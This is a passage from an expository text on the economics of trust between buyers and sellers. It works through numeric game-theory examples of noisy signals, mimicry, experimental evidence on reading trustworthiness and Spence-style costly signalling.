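| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.21 and 0.95 | 8.4 | 13.5 | 3.5 |
| 0.8, 0.2 | 0.37 and 0.90 | 6.3 | 12 | 7 |
| 0.4, 0.1 | 0.37 and 0.78 | 3.15 | 6 | 3.5 |
| 0.9, 0.4 | 0.51 and 0.93 | 5.25 | 13.5 | 14 |
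| 0.6, 0.4 | 0.61 and 0.78 | 2.1 | 9 | 14 |

The third signal is harsh and rejects six honest sellers in ten. The fourth is lenient and passes nine honest sellers in ten, but also four opportunists in ten. When 70 per cent of sellers are honest, buyers do better with the fourth signal, but it makes cheating slightly more profitable than honesty. The third makes honesty more profitable, even though honest sellers lose most of their sales. Which type of seller earns more depends on how often opportunists pass relative to honest sellers.

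The ratio 35/15 appears in both the buyer's rule and the seller's only because a price of 35 splits the gain from trade equally. A lower price makes buyers easier to persuade but shrinks the honest seller's profit. Suppose the signal is good for 80 per cent of honest sellers and 20 per cent of opportunists. At a price of 30, buyers act on a good signal once 27 per cent of sellers are honest, and honest sellers still gain more on average than opportunists, 8 against 6. At a price of 25, honest sellers gain less than opportunists, 4 against 5, so the signal no longer protects them.

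A fee on each sale has a similar effect. *The Evolution of Trust under Institutional Moral Hazard* (Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin, 2025) models a marketplace that labels its sellers good or bad and charges them a commission. In the running example, honest sellers still earn more than opportunists when the fee is 5, with an average profit of 8 against 6. A fee of 10 takes two thirds of the honest seller's profit on each sale but less than a third of the opportunist's, so opportunists then earn more, with an average of 5 against 4.

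The result also depends on the seller's payoff without trade. In the version that Güth and Kliemt published in 2004, a seller who makes no sale gets nothing. With that payoff in the running example, a sale would be worth 50 to an honest seller and 70 to an opportunist, so a/b would need to exceed only 1.4, and even the 0.6/0.4 signal would favor honesty. Missing a sale hurts both types more in that version, but honest sellers miss sales less often.

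Once more than 70 per cent of sellers are honest, buyers without a signal pay every seller. This favors opportunists, so honest sellers earn more only if enough buyers use the signal and refuse sellers who fail it. If a share p of buyers do so with the 0.8/0.2 signal, honest sellers average 50 − 3p and opportunists 70 − 28p, so honest sellers earn more when p is above 0.8. The required share is two thirds for the 0.9/0.1 signal and 89 per cent for the harsh 0.4/0.1 signal. The last two signals in the table would require more than 100 per cent, so a signal that fails the test when honest sellers are few also fails when they are many, even if every buyer uses it.

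### What a buyer would pay for the signal

Getting a signal may take money or time. Its value to a buyer is how much it raises her average payoff, which depends on what she would have done without it.

Without a signal, the buyer refuses if q, the probability that the seller is honest, is below 0.7. Acting on the 0.8/0.2 signal then lets her gain 15 from 80 per cent of honest sellers but makes her lose 35 to 20 per cent of opportunists, so it is worth 12q − 7(1 − q), or 19q − 7. If q is above 0.7, she would have bought anyway. Acting on the signal then saves her 35 with 80 per cent of opportunists but makes her miss a gain of 15 with 20 per cent of honest sellers, so it is worth 28(1 − q) − 3q, or 28 − 31q. Both formulas give 6.3 when q is 0.7, where she would otherwise be indifferent between buying and refusing. At that point, any signal that buyers act on is worth 10.5 × (a − b), where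 a and b are the probabilities of a good signal from an honest seller and an opportunist.

A buyer will therefore never pay more than 6.3 for this signal. If it costs 2 per purchase, she will pay for it only when q is between 0.47 and 0.84, a narrower range than the one in which she would use a free signal. In the model of Güth and colleagues, people sell in half of their encounters but bear the cost of being able to judge sellers in all of them, so that ability can cost at most 3.15 per encounter.

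Looking into someone's past can also reduce their goodwill. Ma, Sanfey and Ma (2020), in *The social cost of gathering information for trust decisions*, point out that people who notice elaborate inquiries may become less willing to repay trust, or more willing if they conclude that the other person would take betrayal badly.

### Why some opportunists always survive

Suppose that the 0.8/0.2 signal costs 2 and each buyer decides before each purchase whether to pay for it. If 95 per cent of sellers are honest, the signal is worth less than 2, so no buyer pays for it. Opportunists then earn more than honest sellers, and the honest share falls. When it drops below 84 per cent, buyers start to pay for the signal. If all of them did, honest sellers would earn 47 and opportunists 42, and the honest share would rise again. The market settles at 84 per cent, where buyers do equally well with or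 without the signal. At that point, four in five buyers pay for it, and both types of seller earn 47.6 on average.

The market reaches the same point from below if at least 47 per cent of sellers are honest at the start. With fewer, the signal is not worth its cost, so nobody checks it, and honesty slowly dies out as it does in a market without a signal. Güth and Kliemt show that as the cost of the 0.8/0.2 signal rises from zero towards 6.3, the share of honest sellers needed at the start rises from 37 to 70 per cent, and the share at which the market settles falls from 90 to 70 per cent. Above 6.3, only the outcome without honest sellers remains.

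Even a free signal leaves some opportunists unless it is perfect. Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin find a single stable mixture of honest and dishonest sellers when the signal costs buyers nothing. For the 0.8/0.2 signal in the running example, that mixture is 90 per cent honest, the upper end of the range in which buyers act on bad signals. A perfect signal that costs 2 would still leave about 6 per cent of sellers dishonest, because buyers would not pay to detect so few opportunists.

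A greater temptation to cheat changes what buyers do but not how many sellers deliver, as in the last few sales of a seller with a reputation. If delivering costs the seller 22 instead of 20, the market still settles at 84 per cent honest sellers, but 87 per cent of buyers must check, instead of 80 per cent, to keep the two types of seller equally well off. This holds as long as the signal still passes the seller's test.

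### Markets that settle and markets that cycle

In the 2000 article by Güth and colleagues, the honest share does not settle. Checking is a habit that some people have and pay for, rather than a choice buyers make at each purchase. The habit spreads when checkers earn more than other people, and honesty spreads in the same way.

When the 0.8/0.2 signal costs 2, the point of balance is again where 84 per cent of sellers are honest and 80 per cent of buyers check. (The article's formula for this point has the two shares in reverse order.) But suppose that 84 per cent of sellers are honest and 86 per cent of buyers check.

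1. Opportunists do worse than honest sellers, so the honest share rises above 84 per cent.
2. Checking no longer pays, and the habit declines. While more than 80 per cent of buyers still check, the honest share goes on rising.
3. Once checkers fall below 80 per cent, opportunists do better and the honest share starts to fall.
4. When it drops below 84 per cent, checking pays again and the habit recovers, which eventually brings honesty back.

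If both shares respond equally fast to a given difference in earnings, the share of honest sellers swings between about 79 and 89 per cent, and the share of buyers who check swings between about 74 and 86 per cent. In the model, these swings stay the same size over time.

The difference lies in how fast buyers respond. Buyers who decide afresh each time stop checking as soon as it stops being worthwhile, so the honest share cannot overshoot. When checking is a habit that spreads through success, it changes more slowly, so many buyers still check after it has stopped being worthwhile. The swings do not fade because checkers' relative earnings depend only on how many sellers are honest, and honest sellers' relative earnings depend only on how many buyers check, so neither share tends to return to balance on its own.

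It is less clear how robust the cycles are. Güth and colleagues prove that they continue under a fairly wide family of rules for how success spreads, but Berninghaus, Güth and Kliemt say in *From Teleology to Evolution* that under other rules the market may settle at the point of balance. They also note that markets in which buyers choose whether to check could cycle a little if the honest share moves in large steps and overshoots. The point of balance is therefore a safer prediction than the movement around it.

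Berninghaus and colleagues also simulated a market in which nobody calculates and every habit, including buying without a signal, spreads through success. With a 0.9/0.1 signal, the market moved in stable cycles when honest sellers gained half as much from a sale as opportunists did. When honest sellers gained only a tenth as much, buyers ended up neither checking nor buying. The seller's test predicts both results, because 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 is more than 0.1 and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 is slightly less.

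How often buyers can identify a seller's type may also be fixed, rather than depend on a choice to check or a habit of checking that spreads. In *Personal Relationships and the Evolution of Trust* (Schliffke 2009), buyers know the seller personally in a fixed share of encounters and know nothing about him in the rest. With the running example's payoffs, all sellers become honest if that share is above 4/7, or about 57 per cent. If it is smaller, the market settles at the break-even level of 70 per cent honest sellers. Honest sellers can take over because buyers still recognize the opportunists they know, however rare opportunists become.

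| How buyers learn about sellers | What happens to the share of honest sellers |
|---|---|
| Each buyer decides whether to pay 2 for the 0.8/0.2 signal | Settles at 84%, or falls to zero if it starts below 47% |
| Every buyer gets the 0.8/0.2 signal free | Settles at 90% if it starts above 37% |
| Checking is a habit that costs 2 and spreads when it pays | Cycles around 84%, or collapses |
| Buyers know a fixed share of sellers personally | Rises to 100% if they know more than 57% of sellers, otherwise settles at 70% |

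### How a few suspicious buyers can revive a market

When checking is a habit, some people continue for a while even though it is unprofitable. Güth and colleagues suggest that these "zealots" can rescue a market where no calculating buyer would pay for information. While q is below 0.7, only checkers buy, apart from those who buy by mistake. Every checker gives honest sellers 12 on average and opportunists 7, so honest sellers become more common however few checkers there are.

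Trade recovers if the honest share of sellers grows enough to make checking the signal worthwhile before buyers stop checking. Suppose 42 per cent of sellers are honest. A good signal then persuades a buyer who checks, but checking is not worth its cost of 2, so fewer buyers check over time while the honest share grows. If both shares respond to earnings at the same speed and about 11 per cent of buyers check at the start, the honest share reaches 47 per cent while some buyers still check. Checking pays from then on, and both shares grow. If only 5 per cent check at the start, checking dies out first and trade does not recover.

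Mistaken purchases make trade harder to restore. An opportunist earns 20 more than an honest seller from a buyer who pays without checking the signal, whereas an honest seller earns 5 more than an opportunist from a buyer who checks it. Honest sellers therefore earn at least as much as opportunists only if there are at least four checkers for every buyer who pays by mistake. If fewer than 37 per cent of sellers are honest, checkers don't help, because they would not buy even after a good signal.

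These models assume two fixed types of seller, but a mixture of types can also emerge by itself. *Evolution of trust and trustworthiness* (McNamara, Stephens and colleagues, 2008) models sellers who can have any probability of delivering and buyers who can pay to see some of a seller's earlier decisions. When buyers can see nothing, nearly all sellers end up dishonest. When they can see two or more decisions, the sellers can split into a group that always cheats and a group that delivers fairly often, while some buyers check and others trust everyone. Buyers who trust everyone make it profitable to always cheat, and buyers who check make it profitable to be fairly reliable. The differences between sellers in turn keep checking worthwhile. Some of these mixtures are stable and others cycle, and cycles become more common as buyers see more past decisions.

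### How much trade a signal restores

For a noisy signal to restore trade in the running example, and keep it going, four conditions have to hold.

1. An honest seller must be more than 2.33 times as likely as an opportunist to get a good signal.
2. Enough sellers must be honest at the start. For the 0.8/0.2 signal the minimum is 37 per cent if it is free and 47 per cent if it costs 2, unless buyers who check out of habit make up the difference.
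3. The signal must cost buyers less than it is worth to them, which is never more than 10.5 × (a − b).
4. Once honest sellers are common, enough buyers must go on using it, which means four in five for the 0.8/0.2 signal.

Buyers must also know roughly what q, a and b are, and opportunists must not learn to copy the signs, since copying raises b.

In the experiment by Bolton and colleagues, 37 per cent of the classroom sellers were willing to deliver, which would only just meet the second condition. With the free 0.8/0.2 signal, buying from a seller with a good signal would be worth 35.07 on average, against 35 for refusing. Buyers would gain so little from the signal that they would not pay even 0.1 for it.

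| Situation | Buyer's average | Honest seller's average | Opportunist's average | Average total for a buyer and a seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% honest, no signal | 35 | 35 | 35 | 70 |
| 60% honest, free 0.8/0.2 signal | 39.4 | 47 | 42 | 84.4 |
| Long run, buyers pay 2 for the signal (84% honest) | 41.9 | 47.6 | 47.6 | 89.5 |
| Long run, free signal (90% honest) | 45.2 | 47.6 | 47.6 | 92.8 |
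| Cooperative benchmark | 50 | 50 | none | 100 |

When 60 per cent of sellers are honest, a free signal restores almost half of the 30 that honest trade could add. As honesty spreads over time, this rises to about three quarters, or two thirds if buyers pay 2 for the signal. The rest is lost because buyers wrongly refuse some honest sellers, some sellers are still opportunists, and buyers may have to pay for the signal. The signal limits the number of opportunists, but in the long run they do as well as honest sellers.

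Sellers often gain more from a signal than the buyers who pay for it. Suppose that 45 per cent of sellers are honest and the 0.8/0.2 signal costs 2. The signal is worth only 1.55 to a buyer, so she does not check and no trade takes place. If she did check, the seller would gain 9.25 on average, and the two together would gain 10.8 before the cost of the signal. Even an opportunist would gain 7 on average, compared with nothing if she does not check. Trade fails here because the buyer has to pay for the signal but gets only about a seventh of the benefit.

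## Whether buyers can read the signs and cheats can copy them

In the running example, a signal favors honesty only if honest sellers give a good impression more than 7/3 (about 2.33) times as often as opportunists. The 0.8/0.2 signal meets this condition by assumption. Real sellers know that buyers look for such signs, and opportunists have more reason than honest sellers to show them, because a sale in the example is worth 35 to an opportunist and only 15 to an honest seller.

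### Judging the sign instead of the seller

The economist Michael Bacharach and the sociologist Diego Gambetta analyzed this problem in 2001. Bigoni, Bortolotti and colleagues (2012) explain in *Trustworthy by Convention* that their analysis starts from trust-warranting properties. These are qualities, such as a conscience or a wish to return a kindness, that make a seller deliver even though he would make more money by cheating.

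A buyer can only judge whether a seller has a conscience from signs that often go with one, such as a steady gaze or a frank description of the item's faults. So she has to judge whether the signs are genuine, which Bacharach and Gambetta called the secondary problem of trust. If buyers paid every seller who showed a certain sign, an opportunist would gain 35 each time he copied it. He will not copy a sign that costs him more than that, so buyers can rely on it. Opportunists will copy a cheaper sign until buyers become suspicious.

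*Strategic dynamics of social mimicry* (2013) models how the amount of mimicry and the effort people put into detecting it affect each other. Suppose every honest seller shows the sign, an opportunist can copy it for 10, and a buyer can inspect it for 2. Inspection exposes four in five copies and never rejects a genuine sign.

If every buyer inspected, a copy would bring in only 7 on average, less than it costs, and opportunists would stop copying. As with a signal that buyers pay for, the market settles where buyers just break even on inspecting. Inspecting a copy saves a buyer 0.8 × 35 = 28 on average, so she breaks even on the cost of 2 when one sign in 14 is a copy. About 89 per cent of buyers then inspect, and opportunists gain nothing by copying.

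If a successful cheat gained 45 instead of 35, 97 per cent of buyers would inspect, but still only one sign in 14 would be a copy. The main result of the 2013 model is that the rate of mimicry depends on how much the targets care about catching mimics, not on how much the mimics stand to gain. Mimicry can therefore be rare even when the stakes are as high as in a genocide, provided inspection is fairly accurate. If inspection exposed only half of the copies, a copy worth 35 if it succeeded would still bring in 17.50 on average even when every buyer inspected, and opportunists would go on copying for as long as buyers paid sellers who passed.

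### Whether a cheat can fake a conscience

Frank relied on signs that people cannot easily produce on purpose, such as a blush. In 1989 the *American Economic Review* published a comment by Joseph Harrington criticizing Frank's model, followed by Frank's reply. Evolutionary biologists later raised an objection about faking itself. Koliofotis (2021) explains and answers it in *The red-beard evolutionary explanation of human sociality*.

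The objection starts from a thought experiment by Richard Dawkins, in which a gene gives its bearers a green beard and makes them kind to anyone else who has one. The gene can spread because its bearers help each other. But a mutant that keeps the beard and loses the kindness does better still, since it receives help without giving any. These "falsebeards" take over, and the kindness disappears. Andy Gardner and Stuart West argued that Frank's model has the same weakness because it assumes that everyone's signs match their character. It leaves out dishonest people with honest signs, who would drive out the honest.

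Koliofotis replies that the objection treats the sign and the behavior as separate traits, whereas in Frank's wider theory one emotion causes both. Sympathy makes a person keep his word, and it also shows in his face and voice. A mutation can remove the honesty only by weakening the sympathy, which changes the face too. Biologists call such a sign an index because a constraint in the body ties it to the quality it indicates. Evolution might in principle produce a separate mechanism for the face, but Koliofotis answers that it mostly modifies existing parts, so two systems that share parts are hard to change separately.

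This is a good answer to an argument about mutations, but a swindler can learn to fake the signs by practicing, as actors do. The emotion a seller shows during a sale may also not be the one that determines whether he sends the parcel. He can sincerely warm to a customer while they talk and feel much less the next morning, when he has her money and still has the item.

Scores become much less useful if even a few opportunists can fake them. In the numerical example of Frank's model, honest sellers can begin to spread however few they are, because no opportunist scores above 4. If one opportunist in 20 could fake a score above 4, then with the running example's payoffs, no score would persuade a buyer unless about 42 per cent of sellers were honest. If one in ten could, opportunists would gain more from their scores than honest sellers would, whatever score buyers required.

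### Predictions after a conversation

The share of correct predictions is a poor measure of how well people read others. If 80 of 100 sellers are honest, a buyer who trusts everybody is right 80 per cent of the time without telling any of them apart. Belot, Bhaskar and van de Ven (2012), in *Can Observers Predict Trustworthiness?*, make a related criticism of earlier studies, which counted people as skilled if they did better than random guessing. Always predicting the more common choice also beats random guessing, and the participants did no better than that. The useful figures for a buyer are a, the chance that an honest seller makes a good impression, and b, the chance that an opportunist does.

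Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan ran the best-known study in 1993. Their 99 participants talked in groups of three for 30 minutes, knowing they would then play a prisoner's dilemma with each other. Players got $2 each if both cooperated and $1 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got $3 and the other got nothing. Each participant also predicted what the other two would do. These predictions were right 11 percentage points more often than random guesses.

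Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016), in *We can see inside*, combined this study with five later ones, three of them their own. The six studies had 702 participants, who talked for 10 to 30 minutes in groups of two to four and made 1,368 predictions. The analysis measured skill by the odds ratio, which is the odds that a cooperator is predicted to cooperate divided by the same odds for a defector. A ratio of 1 means no skill. The combined odds ratio was 2.19, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.34 to 3.57.

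People can therefore read each other to some extent, but probably not well enough for the running example. In terms of a and b, the odds ratio is

a/(1 − a) ÷ b/(1 − b),

which is always larger than a/b when a is larger than b. An odds ratio of 2.19 thus means that a/b is below 2.19, and honest sellers need 2.33. If half of the opportunists make a good impression, 69 per cent of honest sellers do, and a/b is only 1.4. When fewer than 70 per cent of sellers are honest, an opportunist then gains 17.5 on average from buyers who go by their impressions, and an honest seller gains 10.3.

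Whether buyers can read the signs well enough depends on the payoffs. In Kreps's game, where abusing trust brings $15 instead of $10, a/b needs to exceed only 1.5. First movers could achieve this by being strict. With an odds ratio of 2.19, if they trusted 30 per cent of opportunists, they would trust 48 per cent of honest people, making a/b 1.6.

The six studies also had conflicting results. Sparks and colleagues found no skill at predicting cooperation in their first study, which had the largest groups, and an odds ratio of 4.0 in their third. Even that ratio would be enough for the running example only if buyers trusted fewer than about 56 per cent of honest sellers, but participants predicted too much cooperation. In the third study, players also learned what their partners had done, so some may have cooperated to protect their reputations.

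Two features of the design may make these figures overstate how well buyers can read sellers. The players were students at the same university who might meet again. They also chose at the same time, so each choice depended partly on what the player expected the other to do, and a friendly conversation reveals some of that expectation. A seller who already has the money knows what the buyer did, so the buyer can only judge the seller's character. The analysis also left out players who announced that they would defect, but if anything this lowers the measured skill.

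A friend's opinion may be better evidence than a stranger's impression, but the data are thin. In a 2002 study by Jeannette Brosig, the few participants who already knew each other made no mistakes. In the first study by Sparks and colleagues, however, acquaintances were right 70 per cent of the time, below the 74.5 per cent expected from random guessing.

### Predictions from video and photographs

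Belot and colleagues studied a Dutch television show in which two finalists each chose whether to share or grab a prize with a median value of €1,683. If both shared, each got half. If only one shared, the other took everything, and if both grabbed, neither got anything. All 138 players had good reason to look honest, and 43 per cent shared. The researchers showed episodes to 169 observers, mostly students, and paid them for accurate estimates of each player's chance of sharing.

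The observers' average estimate for the whole show was 43 per cent, which was exactly right. When they judged particular players, their average rose to 52 per cent. Seeing an individual seems to make people more trusting than the facts justify, which helps opportunists as well as honest players.

After adjusting for how trusting each observer was, the researchers found that estimates were 7 percentage points higher for players who shared than for players who grabbed. When they converted the estimates to yes or no, observers were right 52 per cent of the time, no better than chance. If observers judged both types equally well, a would be 0.52 and b would be 0.48.

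For a signal that is equally accurate for both types, a/b exceeds 7/3 only if the signal is right more than 70 per cent of the time. Research on lie detection suggests this is hard to achieve. Belot and colleagues cite a review by the psychologist Aldert Vrij, which found that people without special training are right about 54 per cent of the time on average. Estimates across the field run from 42 to 68 per cent, so even the highest is slightly below 70. Federal officers and other trained people do better than average, but few buyers of used books have that training.

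A photograph gives a buyer less to go on than a video. Jaeger, Oud and colleagues (2022), in *Can people detect the trustworthiness of strangers based on their facial appearance?*, found that judgments from photographs were unrelated to how trustworthy the people in them had been. Sparks and colleagues cite several studies in which faces did predict cooperation. In one, by Jan Verplaetse and colleagues (2007), the pictures showed players at the moment they made their decision, whereas a seller chooses the moment his profile picture shows.

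Some signs, such as a seller's sex, are harder to fake than a friendly face. Women on the Dutch show were 19 percentage points more likely to share than men, and observers noticed some of this difference. But Van Den Akker and colleagues found no significant difference of this kind in trust games, so a buyer cannot assume the same pattern holds in her market.

### Promises that nobody asked for

The most informative sign on the show was an unprompted promise to share, which observers almost ignored. Each player could make a short speech before choosing, and 45 of the 138 made such a promise. Of those 45, 33 (about 73 per cent) kept it, while only 28 per cent of those who promised nothing shared.

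Counting each of the 138 players once, 33 of the 59 who shared had volunteered a promise (56 per cent), as had 12 of the 79 who grabbed (15 per cent). This makes a/b about 3.7, well above the ratio honest sellers need, but the figure is shaky because there were only 12 liars. Some players appeared before more observers than others, and if each player is counted once for every prediction about him, a/b falls to 2.2, just below the required ratio.

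| Sign | a | b | a/b | Buyers act on it when q is between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impression after a conversation (if half of opportunists pass) | 0.69 | 0.50 | 1.4 | 0.63 and 0.79 |
| Average lie detection by untrained people | 0.54 | 0.46 | 1.2 | 0.67 and 0.73 |
| Yes-or-no judgment from the show | 0.52 | 0.48 | 1.1 | 0.68 and 0.72 |
| Volunteered promise, counted by player | 0.56 | 0.15 | 3.7 | 0.39 and 0.82 |
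| Volunteered promise, counted by prediction | 0.55 | 0.25 | 2.2 | 0.51 and 0.80 |

Observers raised their estimates of a player's chance of sharing by only about 5 percentage points after a volunteered promise, although players who volunteered one were 45 points more likely to share. Observers also could not tell which of these promises were lies. The promise may have been so informative because observers gave it little weight. A liar on the show gained little from promising, so most players who meant to grab did not do it. If buyers started to pay every seller who volunteered a promise, opportunists would only need to make one too. Honest sellers would lose their advantage once about 24 per cent of opportunists did so, up from 15 per cent. Online, nearly every listing promises prompt delivery, so opportunists already make the promise as often as honest sellers do.

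When the host asked players whether they would share, all but one said yes, so the promises themselves carried no information. Of the 19 players who promised in this way, only 26 per cent, about five people, kept their word. But the way players answered did help observers, who on average raised their estimates by 10 points for players who were telling the truth and lowered them by 4 for players who were lying. Belot and colleagues compare this to the television detective Columbo, who surprises suspects with one last question. The sample is small and the result needs repeating, but it suggests that a buyer may learn more from a question the seller did not expect than from anything the seller has prepared.

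### Generosity before and after people know that it counts

A person's past conduct can be a sign of character even if it had nothing to do with selling. Gambetta and Székely (2014), in *Signs and (counter)signals of trustworthiness*, tested this with the dictator game, in which one person alone decides how much of a sum to give to another. The participants did not know that a trust game would follow, or that its first movers would learn, with some inaccuracy, how generous their partners had been. The participants' gifts therefore could not have been attempts to look trustworthy.

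The researchers then told the second movers what was coming and offered them another dictator game, whose result the first movers would see accurately. Most people who had been generous the first time declined, as did most who had been miserly. Those in the middle were the most likely to play again, many of them to keep first movers from taking them for misers.

Inaccurate reports help to explain this pattern. If an error makes a generous person look average, first movers may still trust her, so she has little reason to pay for a second gift. If an error makes an average person look miserly, they may not trust him. Misers would seem to have the most to gain from a better image, so it is encouraging that most did not try to buy one. But first movers could see both decisions, and misers may have doubted that a gift made for an audience would outweigh what they had given earlier without one.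 Buyers should likewise give more weight to what a seller did before he knew anyone was judging him.

Fehrler and Przepiorka (2013), in *Charitable Giving as a Signal of Trustworthiness*, studied donations by people who knew the rules in advance. At the University of Zurich, 42 second movers could give 6 of their 16 Swiss francs to a charity such as the Red Cross, and 26 did. A first mover with 16 francs then decided how much to send to donors and to non-donors. The experimenters tripled any money the second mover sent back.

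Donors proved more trustworthy. First movers who sent all 16 francs received 21.0 francs on average from donors, a gain of 5, and 12.4 from people who had declined to donate, a loss of 3.6. Donors returned more even though they had less left to share, sending back 27 per cent of what they held, compared with 13 per cent for non-donors.

First movers sent donors 7.2 francs on average and non-donors 4.8, but most of this difference was not due to trust. When the second mover could not send anything back, first movers still gave donors 2.0 francs more than non-donors, apparently as a reward. Fehrler and Przepiorka attribute only about 0.45 francs of the difference to first movers expecting donors to return more. A simpler comparison of the two games gave a similar figure, which could have been due to chance. Refusing to donate also counted against second movers, since first movers sent 6.6 francs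 to those who had the same 16 francs as non-donors but no opportunity to give.

Opportunists had no reason to copy the donors, because a donation cost 6 francs and brought in only 2.4 extra. In the running example, a buyer's trust is worth 35 to an opportunist, so he would donate 6 to win it. A donation would have to cost more than 35 to deter him. An honest seller gains only 15 from a sale, so he would donate that much only if giving the money away were worth more than 20 to him.

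## Costly signals: when honest sellers can pay for what cheats cannot afford

A gift of 6 to charity is too small to deter an opportunist, but a more expensive gesture might. Economists call an act a costly signal when it is worthwhile only for people with some hidden quality. The classic example is education in the job market, where such an act is easier to find than in a single sale.

### How education can sort workers

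Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, asked how employers could tell productive workers from others before hiring. In his example, some workers produce 1 and the rest produce 2, and employers pay each worker what they expect him to produce. Education does not change anyone's output, but productive workers find it easier, so an amount y costs them y/2 and costs the others y.

Suppose employers believe that anyone with at least y* of education produces 2 and that anyone with less produces 1. Getting y* then raises a worker's wage by 1. Less productive workers will not get it if y* is above 1, while productive workers, for whom education costs half as much, will get it if half of y* is below 1. For any y* between 1 and 2, therefore, only productive workers get the education, and employers' beliefs prove correct. This is a separating equilibrium, a stable outcome in which the two types act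 differently and so reveal themselves. If both types act alike, the outcome is a pooling equilibrium, and employers learn nothing.

Spence pointed out that no market force pushes y* to the lowest of these levels. Raising y* from 1.2 to 1.8 costs each productive worker another 0.3 and gives employers no new information. Signalling can even leave everyone worse off. If 30 per cent of workers are less productive and nobody signals, every worker earns the average, 1.7. With signalling, the less productive earn 1, and the productive keep less than 1.5 after paying for their education.

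### Why a single sale is harder

In Spence's job market, both groups gain the same amount, 1, by passing for productive, so education can separate them if it costs the productive less. In one sale of the running example, however, a trusted cheat gains 35 and an honest seller only 15.

Suppose a gesture costs both types of seller the same and persuades every buyer. Both types would make it at a cost of 10, only opportunists at 20, and nobody at 40. There is no cost at which only honest sellers would make it, and a sensible buyer would treat a gesture costing 20 as a sign of dishonesty.

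A gesture costing 10 can still become customary. If 80 per cent of sellers are honest, buyers are willing to pay a seller without knowing whether he is honest. But if they suspect sellers who skip the gesture, every seller will make it, and buyers will never meet a seller who could show them that the suspicion is wrong. Every seller then loses 10, and buyers learn nothing about who is honest.

Diekmann and Przepiorka (2006), in *Signaling Trustworthiness. Theory, Models and Experiments*, state when a gesture separates honest from dishonest sellers in a single sale. It must cost an honest seller less than he gains from the sale and a dishonest seller more than he gains by cheating. Here those gains are 15 and 35, so the gesture must cost the dishonest seller more than 7/3 times as much as the honest one.

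A guarantee on a used car can meet these conditions, because it costs little to a dealer whose cars are sound and a great deal to one who sells lemons. Such a signal is reliable because of what it would cost a cheat, so honest dealers may spend almost nothing on it. But a seller who plans to keep the money and ship nothing will also break his guarantee, unless somebody can make him honour it.

In practice the cost of a gesture varies from seller to seller. Suppose it is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 20 for honest sellers, and any value from 0 to 100 for opportunists. Honest sellers make the gesture if it costs them less than 15, so 75 per cent of them do. Opportunists make it if it costs them less than 35, so 35 per cent of them do. The gesture is then a noisy signal with a = 0.75 and b = 0.35, and buyers should act on it only if more than 52 per cent of sellers are honest. Although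 it costs opportunists five times as much on average, it is less useful to buyers than the 0.8/0.2 signal.

### Sellers who expect to come back

Honest sellers can outspend cheats if they expect more sales. Suppose an honest seller has a two in three chance of making another sale after each one, so that he makes three on average, while a cheat is exposed after his first. At 15 per sale, the honest seller gains 3 × 15 = 45 on average, and the cheat gains 35 from his only sale. If buyers trust only sellers who have spent 40 on something visible, the honest seller still gains 5 and the cheat would lose 5. Any cost between 35 and 45 would deter the cheat and leave the honest seller a profit.

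The legal scholar Eric Posner built a theory of social norms on costly signals. He divides people into long-term types, who care enough about the future to keep up a profitable relationship, and short-term types, who do not. Both are equally selfish. *Signaling Discount Rates*, McAdams's (2000) review of Posner's book, quotes an example in which cooperation will bring a payoff of 10 later. The long-term type values that at 9 today and the short-term type at 7, so only the long-term type would give a gift costing 8. If the only gifts on sale cost 5 or 10, the signal fails, because both types would pay 5 and neither would pay 10. Then either everybody gives a gift costing 5 or nobody gives anything.

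In the running example, a seller with discount factor δ gains 15/(1 − δ) from a series of honest sales. This exceeds the 35 a cheat gains from one sale when δ is above 4/7, the same threshold above which the prospect of future sales makes the seller deliver. So whenever future sales are valuable enough to keep a seller honest, he would pay some price for a signal that a short-term cheat would not. With a two in three chance of another sale, the range of such prices is narrow, from 35 to 45. With a nine in ten chance, he expects ten sales worth 150 in total, and the signal needs to cost only about a quarter of that.

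Such a signal shows how long a seller expects to keep selling, not whether he is honest. Someone with a conscience and one used book to sell gains 15 from the sale, which doesn't cover the signal's cost of 40, so he looks like a cheat. An opportunist who expects enough future sales buys the signal and delivers for as long as those prospects last. If he knows he will make exactly three sales, he can deliver twice and cheat the third buyer, which earns him 15 + 15 + 35 = 65, compared with 45 for an honest seller. The signal therefore works best when sellers do not know which sale will be their last.

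Posner applied the theory to wedding gifts, table manners, voting and displays of patriotism, among much else. Posner (1998), in *Symbols, Signals, and Social Norms in Politics and the Law*, argues that an act becomes a signal when it has the right costs and when history or psychology has made it stand out. McAdams objects that almost any behavior is costly and visible, so the theory risks explaining everything. The theory also implies that old people, who have less future to protect, should follow norms less than others do, which McAdams finds improbable. And someone looking for partners often has less costly ways to win them. Mahoney, in *Norms and Signals*, also doubts that costly signals solve such problems as often as Posner thinks. These objections matter less for marketplace sellers, because the cost of a gesture and the gain from a sale are easier to measure than the value of good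 table manners.

### When the signal creates earnings and when it burns them

Suppose satisfied customers return to the same seller, so a long-term seller and his customer trade three times on average. Short-term sellers cheat at once. A buyer who pays a stranger stands to gain 45 if the seller is long-term and lose 35 if he is short-term, so without any signal she pays if the share of long-term sellers is above 35/80, or about 44 per cent. The table compares the average gain over not trading in a market below that share and one above it, for a signal that costs 40 and benefits nobody.

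| | 25% long-term, no signal | 25% long-term, signal | 60% long-term, no signal | 60% long-term, signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | 0 | 11.25 | 13 | 27 |
| Long-term seller | 0 | 5 | 45 | 5 |
| Short-term seller | 0 | 0 | 35 | 0 |
| Average buyer and seller together | 0 | 12.5 | 54 | 30 |

When long-term sellers are few, the signal makes trade possible. Buyers and long-term sellers gain, and short-term sellers lose nothing, since nobody was paying them before. When long-term sellers are common, buyers would have paid without a signal. The signal still helps buyers avoid cheats, but it leaves every seller worse off, and the total falls by the 40 that each long-term seller spends. The cheats' losses do not lower the total, because cheating only moves money from buyer to seller.

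Diekmann and Przepiorka conclude that signalling customs should mostly develop where honest people are scarce. But a wasteful custom can be hard to abandon, because once buyers refuse anyone who has not spent 40, a long-term seller who saves the 40 loses sales worth 45. *A Difficulty with Oaths* (2003) reaches a similar result for an American order that company heads swear to the accuracy of their financial reports. When the signal is costly, separating the types can be inefficient and can reduce trust in general.

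The waste would disappear if the seller gave the 40 to the buyer as a gift. But offering gifts worth 40 before anyone has paid will attract people who don't intend to buy. This is a reason for sellers to choose gestures that are worth little to the recipient.

### Giving honest players something to buy

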